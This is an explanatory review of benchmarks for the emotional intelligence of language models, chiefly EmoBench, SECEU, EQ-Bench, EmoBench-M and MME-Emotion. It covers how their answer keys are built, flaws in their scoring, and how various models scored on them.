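Sabour and colleagues first gave GPT-4 descriptions of their categories and asked it for scenarios. It wrote better drafts than the other models they tried, but the drafts named the characters' emotions and stated the causes. A reader who is told that a man is sad because he lost his watch doesn't have to infer what he feels or why. So the team used the drafts as a source of topics and wrote every scenario in the benchmark by hand. They acknowledge that even this use of GPT-4 may have biased the questions.

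The researchers wrote the questions themselves. Each invented scenarios with one to three people, labelled each person's emotion and its cause, and wrote the wrong options. A colleague translated each question between English and Chinese and reviewed it with two others. The understanding half of the benchmark has 200 questions but only 121 scenarios, because the team asked about each person separately. So the questions are not fully independent, and a model that misreads one scenario can lose two or three marks.

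The team based the emotion labels on Robert Plutchik's wheel of emotions, which has eight basic emotions that vary in strength and mix to form others. Weak disgust is boredom, strong disgust is loathing, and disgust mixed with sadness is remorse. The instructions for human participants include some surprising mixtures, such as joy plus anger for pride and joy plus fear for guilt. This matters little, since test-takers choose among the labels and don't need to know the mixtures. The team also added "unbothered" and "oblivious" for people who feel nothing in particular, which is useful when a character hasn't noticed what is going on.

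### Asking for the emotion and then the cause

For each person in a scenario, the model picks an emotion from one list and then a reason from another, and it scores only if both are right. Each list has six options in the sample question that Sabour and colleagues gave their participants, so a random guess would be right 1/6 × 1/6 of the time, or 2.8%. Random guessing scored 2.62% over all 200 questions. It scored 24.12% on the other half of the benchmark, where each dilemma has one question with four options.

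The second question is meant to catch lucky guesses and shortcuts. A model that always connects losing something with sadness will often name the right emotion, but it is less likely to identify why this person minds losing this object. A joint score, which requires both answers to be correct, looks harsh and doesn't show which question the model got wrong. If a model answered 77% of the emotion questions and 77% of the cause questions correctly, and its mistakes on the two were unrelated, its joint score would be only 59%.

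In one published item, a teacher gives F as his highest mark because he believes that F stands for "Full". The narrator has just got an F in yesterday's hard test, and the model must choose whether the narrator feels disappointment, nervousness, pride or sadness. The correct answer is pride. The models tested tended to choose disappointment, on the grounds that the narrator had failed a difficult test. Sabour and colleagues adapted this type of scenario from the "strange stories" that Francesca Happé wrote in 1994 to study autism. In these scenarios, an odd premise reverses what an event usually means, so a model that relies on the usual meaning gets the wrong answer.

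The item works well as a trap, but it tests knowledge of emotions less well. Pride is the only pleasant option, so a reader who works out that an F is good news can choose it without having to tell one pleasant emotion from another. The item would be harder if the list included relief and gratitude. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 sentences, removes this shortcut. Each sentence describes two people with contrasting reactions to the same event, such as a committee's decision to accept Mina's application and turn down Evan's. The five options for each person are either all pleasant or all unpleasant, so knowing that Evan got bad news doesn't help the model choose among his.

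### Dividing four quarter-points

The application half of EmoBench consists of 200 dilemmas, each with four possible actions or replies. The writers tried to make every option plausible, which made it harder to say which was best. The two people who had written and translated each dilemma and two other team members scored its options separately. Each annotator had four quarter-points, and could put them all on one option if sure or split them if two options had merit. The option with the highest average score became the right answer.

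In one dilemma, Robert has an old red T-shirt that he wants to throw out. His friend Andrew borrows it for a party and loses it. The table shows how four annotators might have marked the options. The marks are invented, but the winning option matches the published key.

| | Express forgiveness and understanding | Ask for a replacement | Say it's okay, as the shirt had no value to him | Lend Andrew nothing in future |
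|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Annotator 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

After this step, the averages no longer affect the score. A model gets one mark for choosing to say the shirt had no value, but nothing for choosing either forgiveness or a vow never to lend Andrew anything again, even though these annotators gave forgiveness a quarter of their points and the vow none.

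Sabour and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the annotators agreed. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The dilemmas scored 0.852. If two annotators would agree a quarter of the time by chance, this score means they agreed on about 89% of their choices (0.25 + 0.852 × 0.75 = 0.889). The team concluded that most of the questions have an objectively correct answer.

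The agreement score cannot support a claim that strong, because two of the four annotators had already worked on each question, and at least one of them knew what its writer had intended. The team also rewrote dilemmas in which two options seemed equally good, changing one option to be sensible in general but impractical in that situation. This is good practice because it removes questions that nobody could mark fairly, but it means that the team measured agreement on dilemmas it had edited to produce agreement. Fleiss' kappa is also meant for annotators who each choose one category, and Sabour and colleagues do not explain how they applied it to split marks.

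### Keys that a reader could dispute

The sample question about understanding, which the team wrote to show participants how the test works, has a debatable answer. The narrator and James are coworkers and have been best friends for over a decade. Both work hard to win the employee of the year award, and James wins it. The correct emotions are disappointment and admiration. The debatable part is the second question, which asks why the narrator feels them. In two of the six options, the narrator cares for James and believes he worked hard, which explains the admiration, and neither option accuses the boss of bias. In one, the narrator is disappointed because "I think I wasn't good enough to win the award". In the other, the narrator is upset that James won instead.

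The key accepts only the first. Yet nothing in the scenario suggests that the narrator doubts their own ability, and being upset at losing to a friend is an ordinary reason for disappointment. Being upset at a friend's victory is arguably closer to jealousy, which isn't among the emotions in the right answer to the first question, but that distinction is too fine to decide the whole mark. Someone who chooses disappointment and admiration, and then the second explanation, scores zero for the question, the same as someone who thinks the narrator is amused.

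The T-shirt dilemma is open to a similar objection. Telling Andrew that the shirt was worthless may relieve his guilt better than forgiveness would, because it means there is nothing to forgive. It could also come across as an admission that Robert lent him rubbish. Which reply is kinder depends on how the two friends talk to each other, which the scenario doesn't describe. Where several options were plausible, participants were told to choose "the most likely/useful one", but the most likely option can differ from the most useful.

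In another item, the narrator is afraid of heights, finds the elevator out of order and climbs the stairs to an office on the top floor, regarding the climb as a nice little exercise. Models usually answered fear. Sabour and colleagues reasonably count this as a mistake, because someone with a phobia of heights isn't necessarily afraid on every staircase. But the other options were excitement, disapproval and nervousness. Only excitement fits a person in good spirits, and it is a strong word for how someone feels during mild exercise. The reader has to choose the least bad label, which takes skill at tests as much as an understanding of people.

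### How models have scored on EmoBench

Sabour and colleagues put each question to a model five times and took its most common answer. Models tend to pick options in certain positions more often, so the researchers repeated this with four different orderings and averaged the results. GPT-4 answered 59.8% of the understanding questions correctly in English and 54.1% in Chinese, while no other model reached 40% in either language. GPT-4 did worst on perspective taking, at 50.4% in English, and best on complex emotions, at 72.5%.

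On the dilemmas, GPT-4 scored 75.5% in English, and the other models came much closer to it. The researchers attribute the higher scores and smaller gap partly to asking only one question per dilemma. They also acknowledge that the dilemmas were more likely to follow familiar patterns, because their main aim in that half was to try out a new kind of task.

Asking the models to reason step by step rarely helped, and on the English dilemmas it cut the score of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, from 50.1% to 31.9%. The team had hoped the models would follow the events and the changes in each character's feelings, but their reasoning mostly judged each option in turn. Smaller models sometimes discussed why modern society needs empathy, or rejected all the options. Many people also take multiple-choice tests by working through the options, so doing this isn't clear evidence that a model understands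 emotions poorly.

The wrong answers show where the models' reasoning failed. In one item, Susan gets a job offer after many rejections and starts crying, and her mother walks in, sees her and runs to embrace her. The models answered that the mother was delighted about the job, but she had just arrived and couldn't have known about it. On the dilemmas, the models preferred generally good advice regardless of who was involved. When Peter's friend teased him about video games, for example, they chose the apology over the joke because it showed accountability.

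Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran EmoBench on several models from 2024 and 2025 in *MICA*, a paper on training models for emotional-support conversations. In *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning*, Sreedar, Pillay and Patade (2026) ran it on Mistral 7B, a small open model, before and after training the model on questions of the same kind. The 2024 scores in the table are for English.

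| Model or method | Understanding (%) | Application (%) | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.6 | 24.1 | Sabour and colleagues |
| Always the most frequent option | 11.5 | 37.0 | Sabour and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B | 18.1 | 55.9 | Sabour and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.1 | 61.4 | Sabour and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 59.8 | 75.5 | Sabour and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.0 | 70.0 | Zhang, Sun and colleagues |
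| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.0 | 73.0 | Zhang, Sun and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.0 | 73.0 | Zhang, Sun and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.0 | 74.0 | Zhang, Sun and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B before training | 10.5 | 40.5 | Sreedar and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B after training | 20.5 | 60.0 | Sreedar and colleagues |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the GPT-4 that Sabour and colleagues tested, though it is a far more capable model. With 200 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of roughly seven points either way, so the two-point difference on understanding could easily be due to chance. The two teams may also have used different prompts, and Sabour and colleagues warn that their choice of prompt could have significantly affected their results. The table does not include the newest models of 2026, which might do better.

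If the plateau is real, there are at least two possible explanations. Models' reasoning about other people's feelings may have improved more slowly than their mathematics or programming, or strong models may lose marks on questions like the one about James, where they have good reasons for preferring another answer. A researcher could test these explanations by collecting the questions that several strong models get wrong in the same way and asking new people, who haven't seen the key, to answer them. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for any of these scores. Sabour and colleagues put the questions online, so later models could have seen them in training, but models that had memorised the key would presumably score higher.

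The results for Mistral 7B show how far practice can raise a score. Sreedar and colleagues had one AI agent play a therapy client and another the therapist, then turned their conversations into more than 3,000 multiple-choice training questions with explanations. They modeled the questions on EmoBench's structure and kept EmoBench's own questions for testing. Before training, the model's score on understanding was slightly lower than it would have got by always choosing the most frequent option, and its score on the dilemmas was only slightly higher. After training, its score on the dilemmas was close to GPT-3.5's. The model may have learned something general about emotions, or it may have learned how to answer this type of question, and we can't tell which from the scores. A language model wrote all the training material, which is curious because Sabour and colleagues had rejected a language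 model's drafts as too easy.

Training on conversations had a much smaller effect on EmoBench scores. Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to support simulated users in distress. Its score on a test of such conversations rose from 68.9 to 84.2, but its overall EmoBench score rose only from 56.5% to 58.2%.

### Averaging people's answers

*Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a form of consensus scoring, which takes the correct answers from a group's responses. Its test, the Situational Evaluation of Complex Emotional Understanding (SECEU), has 40 short scenarios from school, family and social life, each with a twist meant to arouse mixed feelings. The test-taker divides ten points among four emotions according to how strongly the character feels each one. Wang and colleagues gave the test to 541 university students in China, told them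 that there were no correct or incorrect answers, and then used their average responses as the correct answers. The researchers justify this method by assuming that groups have collective knowledge of emotion.

In the first item, Wang's homemade model aeroplane falls from the sky a minute after take-off. When she inspects it, she finds a part she could improve. On average, the students gave 3.56 points to expectant, 3.09 to excited, 1.78 to joyful and 1.57 to frustrated.

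The score for an item is the Euclidean distance between a person's answer and the key. If the answer is a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄ and the key is k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄, the distance is

d = √((a₁ − k₁)² + (a₂ − k₂)² + (a₃ − k₃)² + (a₄ − k₄)²)

A lower distance is better. Suppose that someone thinks Wang would mostly be frustrated and gives that emotion five points.

| | Expectant | Excited | Joyful | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
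| Invented answer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Key | 3.56 | 3.09 | 1.78 | 1.57 |
| Difference | −1.56 | −1.09 | −0.78 | +3.43 |
| Difference squared | 2.43 | 1.19 | 0.61 | 11.76 |

The squares add up to 15.99, and the square root is 4.00. The total score is the average distance over the 40 items. The students' mean total was 2.79, with a standard deviation of 0.82. The researchers converted totals to an "EQ" on the scale of an IQ test, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone with a distance of 4.00 on every item would have an EQ of 100 + 15 × (2.79 − 4.00) / 0.82, or about 78.

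This method gives partial credit, which EmoBench's doesn't, and lets the test-taker report mixed feelings in proportion. But the published examples show that someone can score well without reading the stories. Giving each emotion 2.5 points on the aeroplane item would put them only 1.69 from the key. The second item is about Aunt Li, who takes care of her health but has a malignant tumour with little chance of a cure. Its key is 3.45 for desperate, 2.33 for sad, 2.17 for helpless and 2.04 for fear, so an even split is 1.12 away. The students' average distance was at least 2.19 on every item in the test, so an even split beats the average student on both examples. If the other 38 items were similar, someone who always split the points evenly would have an EQ of about 125.

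Averaging hundreds of answers evens them out. One student may give Aunt Li seven points for despair and another seven for sadness, and the average of many such answers has moderate amounts of each. An even split is never far from such a key, while an answer that strongly favors one emotion usually is, even if many people gave it. Two published items aren't enough to show how well an even split would do on the whole test, but anyone who uses SECEU should run it as a baseline, as Sabour and colleagues did with random guessing.

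GPT-4 had an EQ of 117 and did better than 89% of the students. Text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 114, the first Claude 106, GPT-3.5-Turbo 103 and Koala, an open model, 83. Three models couldn't complete the test. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and the results table shows each one's best performance, which in some cases required special prompts. The models took the test in English, while the answer key came from students in China.

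Babbage, a small OpenAI model not trained to follow instructions, needed special prompts to finish the test, yet it had an EQ of exactly 100, the human average. Wang and colleagues also measured how closely each model's pattern of scores across items correlated with people's. Babbage's correlation was −0.12, compared with an average of 0.20 between one student and the rest, and the researchers concluded that some models reached human-level scores by a mechanism unlike the human one. Spreading the points fairly evenly would be one such mechanism. Koala, which had the lowest score, had the most human-like pattern, at 0.43. But the students varied a lot in which items they found hard, so matching their pattern is only weak evidence that a model thinks like a person.

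The evidence for the test is better among people. Its items correlate closely, with an internal consistency of 0.94. Three invited experts, a human-resources professional, a specialist in psychological testing and an associate professor of psychology, each did better than at least 73% of the students. Their results suggest that people who work with emotions come closer to the average view, but the experts could also have scored well simply by giving more moderate answers.

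### Rating each emotion in a dialogue

In EQ-Bench, which Samuel Paech published in 2023, the model also answers with numbers. It reads a short dialogue, usually a scene of conflict or tension, and rates how strongly one character might be feeling each of several emotions. It loses more marks the further its ratings are from the reference answers.

The first version had 60 questions and the second has 171. According to the project's notes, reproduced on the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the second version separates models better, and its scores depend less on things like the wording of the prompt or the model's randomness setting. If all questions are equally noisy, the added questions alone would reduce the random error in the overall score by about 40%.

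The second version also changed the scoring from "normalised" to "full scale". Normalised scoring adjusts a model's ratings to a common total before comparing them with the key, so only the proportions count. If one model rates a character's anger at 8, her hurt at 4 and her embarrassment at 4, and another gives 4, 2 and 2, their normalised answers are identical, although the first describes someone furious and the second someone mildly annoyed. Full-scale scoring compares the unadjusted ratings with the key, so it also tests whether the model can judge how strong a feeling is. SECEU's rule that the points must add up to ten has the same limitation as normalising, because a character who feels a little of everything gets the same answer as one overwhelmed by everything.

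EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, describes two further scoring steps. The first passes small differences through an S-shaped curve, so that being off by one point counts for very little. Nobody can say whether a character's anger is a 6 or a 7, so a benchmark shouldn't rank models by such differences. The second step applies a constant chosen so that random answers score zero, which makes the other scores easier to interpret.

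Because of these changes, scores from the two versions are not comparable, and the project asks people to state which one they used. Scores can now also be confused with those from a third test. By May 2025, the EQ-Bench website listed the test with reference answers as "Legacy", and its main leaderboard ranked models on role-plays judged by another language model.

### What a single right answer costs

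With a fixed answer key, another laboratory can run the same questions later, mark them without hiring anyone and get the same score for the same answers. Publishing the questions and answers also makes the benchmark's judgements, such as the one about James and the award, easier to dispute than a judge's general impression of a long conversation.

Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that emotions are not objective and that people may respond very differently to the same situation. They say their questions need only general common sense, and that they required one option to be clearly better than the rest and had four people check that it was. They left finer differences of personality for later work. For example, someone who deals with conflict by joking may get less angry than a serious person would.

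This defence works well where the text determines the answer. Susan's mother can't be delighted about an offer she hasn't heard of, whatever her temperament. A question can have one right answer even when its characters react differently to the same event. In one of EmoBench's examples, Anna comes from a culture in which lateness is rude, and Jonah comes from one in which punctuality matters little. When Anna arrives late to meet him, she is embarrassed and he is unbothered. The scenario states the cultural difference, so the reader doesn't have to guess it.

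The defence is weaker for the dilemmas, because what someone should say to a friend depends on taste and custom as well as facts. To make the annotation reliable, Sabour and colleagues used only situations that all the annotators had experienced. They recognise that this narrowed the range of topics and relationships, but it also made agreement more likely. Four colleagues who have all been through a situation may share assumptions about it that people elsewhere don't. If so, a model trained on other people's assumptions will lose marks for following different customs. The annotators' agreement is evidence of a shared view, as it was for the experts who set the answer keys for the human tests.

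Numerical answer keys avoid only some of these problems. If half the people who take a SECEU item give all ten points to pride and the other half give all ten to relief, the key becomes five points for each. Nobody gave that answer, and everyone is at a distance of 7.07 from it. The average hides a disagreement that a good account of the situation would mention. EQ-Bench's ratings can show a character feeling several emotions at once, but the benchmark still compares the model's ratings with one set of intensities.

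Most of the benefits of a fixed key don't require a single right answer. EmoBench could use its annotators' quarter-points to give partial credit. With the invented marks for the T-shirt question, a model that chose forgiveness could earn 0.25 instead of nothing, and the scoring would still be automatic. The old objection to consensus scoring, that it rewards conventional answers, would apply to partial credit too, but a single key chosen by the same votes rewards them more strictly. Builders could also publish the votes, so that readers could compare how a model does on questions that divided the annotators and on those that didn't. A single key remains common practice. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, published in September 2026 with results for models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, still marks every answer against one label that its makers chose after comparing human judgements.

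## Building tests from video with sound

Video benchmarks mostly take their answer keys from older datasets. For EmoBench-M, Hu and colleagues reviewed the clips in such datasets, removed those whose labels they doubted, and turned the remaining 5,646 into questions. The benchmark's quality therefore depends on what the older datasets contained and how well the team checked them.

### Thirteen tasks from twelve datasets

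*Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists where most of these datasets come from. The table is organized by the benchmark's three levels: basic recognition, conversation and social complexity.

| Level | Task | Source | What the clips show | Answer options | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emotion in song | RAVDESS | Performers singing fixed lines | 6 | 500 |
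| 1 | Emotion in speech | RAVDESS | Performers speaking fixed lines | 8 | 500 |
| 1 | Opinion sentiment | CMU-MOSI | People giving opinions on YouTube | 3 | 500 |
| 1 | Emotion intensity | CMU-MOSEI | People giving opinions on YouTube | 3 | 500 |
| 1 | Stock comments | FMSA-SC | People commenting on shares | 5 | 250 |
| 2 | Fine-grained dialogue emotion | MER2023 | Chinese films, television and web videos | 6 | 411 |
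| 2 | Presentation emotion | CH-SIMS v2 | Chinese films and television | 3 | 500 |
| 2 | Face-centred dialogue | CH-SIMS | Conversations with a focus on faces | 3 | 457 |
| 2 | Emotion and intent | MC-EIU | Conversations | 7 emotions, 8 intents | 500 |
| 2 | Dialogue among several people | MELD | The sitcom *Friends* | 7 | 500 |
| 3 | Humour | UR-FUNNY | TED talks | 2 | 448 |
| 3 | Sarcasm | MUStARD | Television series | 2 | 500 |
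| 3 | Explaining laughter | SMILE | Scenes with audience laughter, such as *The Big Bang Theory* | Written answer | 80 |

In most tasks the model gets the clip, a transcript of the speaker's words and a list of labels. For example, a woman on YouTube says "I think it's really good", and the model chooses between neutral, negative and positive. The prompts for song and speech leave out the transcript, which wouldn't help identify the emotion because the RAVDESS performers repeat the same lines in every mood.

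Some tasks do not match their descriptions. Hu and colleagues say the emotion-intensity task involves naming specific emotions and judging their strength, but its only possible answers are neutral, negative and positive. They also say the presentation task covers formal presentations, but Wu and colleagues say its source is Chinese films and television.

In the laughter task, the model must explain in at most 40 words why an audience laughed. In the published example, Howard has asked about peanut oil and Sheldon offers him epinephrine. The reference answer attributes the laugh to Sheldon's lack of social awareness. The prompt describes the scene in writing, with the dialogue, a caption, codes for facial movements and six measurements of the voice, so a model could do fairly well through reading comprehension.

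### Which clips the filter keeps

Hu and colleagues had three graduate students, all with research experience in affective computing, relabel every clip. A clip stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of the students chose its original label.

One of the clips from *Friends* has the line "Who told you that?" Suppose its original label is surprise. The votes below are invented.

| The students' labels | Most common label | Result |
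|---|---|---|
| Surprise, surprise, anger | Surprise | The clip stays |
| Anger, anger, surprise | Anger | The clip goes |
| Surprise, anger, neutral | None | The published rule doesn't cover this |

In the middle row, the original annotators and one student heard surprise, and two students heard anger. The line could well express both, so the filter removes the clip. The filter also deletes mislabelled clips instead of correcting them. If all three students heard anger, the clip would probably be a clear case of anger with a wrong label, but the filter would still remove it.

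The filter is more likely to remove a clip the more viewers disagree about it, but some ambiguous clips remain. If a share p of viewers would give a clip its original label, and a three-way split counts as a failure, the clip stays when at least two of three students choose that label. The probability of this is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is 99% when p is 95%, 65% when p is 60%, and 35% when p is 40%.

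Annotators often disagree about which emotion a clip shows. In *EmoS*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label 4,403 clips from CH-SIMS v2 with basic emotions. All three agreed on only 45% of the clips, and on 8% they gave three different answers.

Hu and colleagues defend the filter by saying they prefer reliable labels to ambiguous ones, so that comparisons between models are fair. That is sensible, but a filter like this also makes a benchmark easier and less like ordinary life. Viewers would disagree about a friend who says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, for example, and working out what she means takes more emotional intelligence than recognising a shout as anger.

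EmoBench-M doesn't report how many clips the filter removed. The number matters for UR-FUNNY, which has 16,514 clips according to Wu and colleagues, because EmoBench-M uses only 448 of them. Either the students rejected nearly all the clips or, more likely, the team started from a small part of the dataset.

### Trimming the largest class

If more than 500 clips for a task passed the filter, Hu and colleagues deleted clips one at a time until 500 remained, each time choosing at random from the label with the most clips. Suppose 700 clips pass, of which 400 are neutral, 150 joyful, 100 angry and 50 fearful. The team would delete 200 neutral clips and no others, reducing the neutral share of the task from 57% to 40%.

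Without this step, a model could do well on some datasets by answering "neutral" whenever it was unsure. In the 5,000 clips that Guo and colleagues selected from MELD, 46% of the usable labels were neutral, and they attribute Gemini 3's modest 61% accuracy on their own benchmark to a bias towards neutral. But trimming means the scores no longer estimate how often a model would be right about ordinary conversation, most of which is not very emotional.

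### How models have scored on EmoBench-M

The current version of the paper has results for 27 models, some of which are in the table. Hu and colleagues average the task scores within each level and then average the three level scores.

| Model | Basic recognition | Conversation | Social complexity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 23.1 | 19.8 | 33.3 | 25.4 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | 36.9 | 30.7 | 54.1 | 40.6 |
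| Qwen2-Audio 7B | 59.9 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 46.7 | 47.7 | 67.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 54.8 | 47.9 | 72.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 57.8 | 55.2 | 67.3 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 57.7 | 54.2 | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 53.4 | 72.0 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 62.0 | 56.2 | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 57.5 | 77.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 69.3 | 62.3 | 80.0 | 70.5 |

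Gemini 3.0 Pro scored highest at every level, although GPT-5.2 was at a disadvantage because the team gave it pictures and text without sound. The largest recent gain was in sarcasm, where Gemini 2.0 Flash got 64.8% of clips right and Gemini 3.0 Pro got 85.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing. When Gemini 3.0 Pro made mistakes in the basic tasks, it tended to confuse similar emotions, such as fearful with sad, or calm with happy or neutral. RAVDESS includes both "calm" and "neutral" as answers, and many people would struggle to hear the difference in a song.

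The averaging gives some clips far more weight than others. The 80 laughter clips make up a third of their level's score, and so a ninth of the overall score, while the 500 songs make up a fifteenth of the overall score. One laughter clip therefore counts about ten times as much as one song.

One task makes conversation look like the hardest level. The task on emotion and intent uses a joint score, like EmoBench's understanding questions, and a random guess succeeds only 1.8% of the time. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 12.6% on it, Gemini 3.0 Flash 14.6% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 11.1%. Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged about 75% on the other four conversation tasks, better than it did on basic recognition.

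A model would get a joint score of 12.6% if it were right about 35% of the time on each label and its mistakes were unrelated. That rate is low for models that name emotions correctly in most other clips. The labels may be part of the reason. In the published example, someone says "How did you even get in, you weirdo? -Yeah, yeah, really?" The words seem to come from two people. The emotion could be surprise, disgust or anger, and the intent could be questioning or, for the second half, acknowledging. New people should try the task before anyone attributes the low score to the models, as with EmoBench's hardest questions.

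Models that reason at length before answering did no better overall. The "thinking" version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.7 points below the ordinary one, and the thinking version of Qwen3-VL 8B scored 6.2 points below. Hu and colleagues conclude that these tasks depend more on perceiving than on complex reasoning. Qwen3-VL's results on individual tasks fit that conclusion. When it reasoned first, its accuracy on acted speech halved, from 43.2% to 21.6%, while its accuracy on opinion videos, where the words help, rose from 77.6% to 81.0%. But the comparison covers only two pairs of models, one of them small, so it is weak evidence about later reasoning models.

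For the laughter task, a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares each explanation with the human reference and gives it 1 to 5 points for logic and 1 to 5 for its connection to the sights and sounds of the clip. Its scores correlated at only 0.40 with people's. Older automatic measures, which count shared words or compare meanings, did worse, at 0.29 to 0.32. The team also reports a cosine similarity of 0.94 between the judge's scores and people's, but cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers, and even the worst of the older measures reached 0.74. The judge does not receive the clip, so it can assess the connection to sights and sounds only through what the reference mentions. On this task GPT-5.2 scored 76.2, the thinking version of the small Qwen3-VL 75.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro 71.0. These differences mean very little, because the test has only 80 clips and the judge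 is so unreliable.

### MME-Emotion and marks for reasoning

EmoBench-M mostly checks whether the final label is right. In *MME-Emotion*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also checked whether a model has good reasons for its answer. They took 6,500 clips from the test portions of twelve public datasets, five of which also supply EmoBench-M, and sorted them into eight tasks with at least 500 clips each. They tested 20 models, and the table gives the percentage of labels each model got right.

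| Task | Categories | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in laboratory recordings | 9 | 22.6 | Audio-Reasoner, 32.6 |
| Emotion "in the wild" | 15 | 36.7 | HumanOmni, 52.8 |
| Emotion in noisy clips | 6 | 57.6 | HumanOmni, 68.4 |
| Fine-grained emotion, one or several | | 38.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 38.6 |
| Several emotions at once | | 50.6 | Qwen2-Audio, 53.5 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 48.2 | Audio-Reasoner, 62.2 |
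| Fine-grained sentiment | 9 | 16.6 | Audio-Reasoner, 30.5 |
| Intent | 9 | 28.1 | Qwen2-VL 72B, 30.7 |

Noisy clips look easier than clean ones, probably because models choose among six categories for them instead of nine or fifteen. Chance scores would help with such comparisons, but the paper doesn't give any.

The grading has four steps:

1. The model watches the clip, thinks step by step and picks from a list of labels.
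2. GPT-4.1 breaks its answer into short steps, with the chosen label as the last one.
3. Because the judge can't take in sound, another model, Qwen2-Audio, writes a description of the speaker's voice.
4. GPT-4o, the judge, receives frames from the video, the description of the voice, the correct label and the list of steps, and marks each step 0 or 1.

This produces three scores. The recognition score is the accuracy of the label. The reasoning score is the proportion of the other steps that the judge accepts. The chain-of-thought score is the average of the two. If a model gives four reasons, the judge accepts three of them, and the label is wrong, the model scores 0 for recognition, 75 for reasoning and 37.5 overall. A model that gives the right label without any reasons scores 100 for recognition, 0 for reasoning and 50 overall.

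For clips with several correct emotions, the recognition score is the share of those emotions that the model names. The formula doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so a model that listed every label would get full marks. Video-LLaVA, one of the weaker models on most tasks, scored 52.7% on these clips, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its answers there were several times longer than its average on the whole benchmark, so it may have scored well by naming a lot of emotions.

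The reasoning score is lenient too. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tell the judge to reject only steps that clearly contradict the evidence. One step in their own example is to observe the setting and the characters, which no evidence could contradict. They also give the model that describes the voice the emotion marked as correct, and ask which features of the sound reflect it. If the label is fear, the model will look for trembling, and it will produce a supporting description even if the label is wrong.

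Under these rules, GPT-4o had the highest reasoning score of all 20 models (79.8) but a below-average recognition score (27.8, against an average of 29.4). Either it reasons well but usually picks the wrong label, or it writes the kind of plausible, careful observations that the judge accepts. The judge was also GPT-4o, which may have raised its reasoning score.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4o, against five human experts on 373 steps from 100 answers. Agreement was very high, with a rank correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.86. This is much better than the 0.40 for laughter explanations, but the task is also much easier. The experts and the judge marked each step right or wrong, and the 373 steps seem to include the final ones, which only require checking whether two labels match. The check shows that GPT-4o applies the rules as people do, but it can't show whether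 those rules pick out good reasoning.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best chain-of-thought score, 56.0, followed by Audio-Reasoner, a small audio-only model, at 54.8, and GPT-4o at 53.8. The team reports that models whose answers had more steps tended to score higher, and recommends training models to reason more deeply about emotions. Much of this pattern, which seems to contradict the EmoBench-M results, comes from the scoring. A model that answers in one word gives the judge no steps to accept, so it gets almost no credit for reasoning. HumanOmni, which answers this way, had the fourth-highest recognition score, 36.0, but one of the lowest chain-of-thought scores, 18.1.

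Both papers tested Qwen2.5-VL 72B, which processes video but not sound. On MME-Emotion's sentiment task, which has three categories, it got 37.5% right, barely better than guessing. On EmoBench-M's two sets of opinion videos, also with three options, it got 72.4% and 62.7%. The two benchmarks share three datasets of this kind, so the footage can't differ that much. EmoBench-M's filter accounts for some of the gap, but the more obvious reason is that its prompts include the speaker's words, while MME-Emotion's published prompts don't. A model's score for emotional intelligence on video may therefore depend heavily on what the prompt includes.

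### What recycled clips bring with them

A lot of the emotion in these benchmarks is acted. RAVDESS, MELD, MUStARD and CH-SIMS v2 alone supply 2,500 of EmoBench-M's 5,646 clips, or 44%. Actors make feelings clear to an audience, while people at work or at home often try to hide theirs. Sitcoms also have laugh tracks, and Guo and colleagues had to discard MELD clips in which the laughter drowned out the speech. Acting also rules out self-reported labels, because nobody can ask a character in *Friends* what she felt. The label can only record what the performer meant to show or what viewers thought they saw.

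The labels are often doubtful. When Guo and colleagues had 5,000 clips from MELD labelled again, the basic emotion changed in 1,031 cases, or 24.2% of the clips not marked "unsure". Some clips appeared twice with different labels, which are plain mistakes, but most of the changes reflect differences of opinion. Some of their annotators chose "neutral" whenever they hesitated, and others split one feeling into several. Fewer than half of the new labels had an estimated confidence of 0.7 or more, so they aren't certain either. At that rate of disagreement, a model that agreed perfectly with the new labels would score about 76% on the old ones. EmoBench-M's filter should have caught many of these clips, but MME-Emotion relies on the original labels.

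Other labels are indirect. Wu and colleagues note that UR-FUNNY counts a line in a TED talk as humorous if the transcript marks laughter after it. This takes little work and is fairly objective, but audiences also laugh out of politeness and stay silent at some good jokes.

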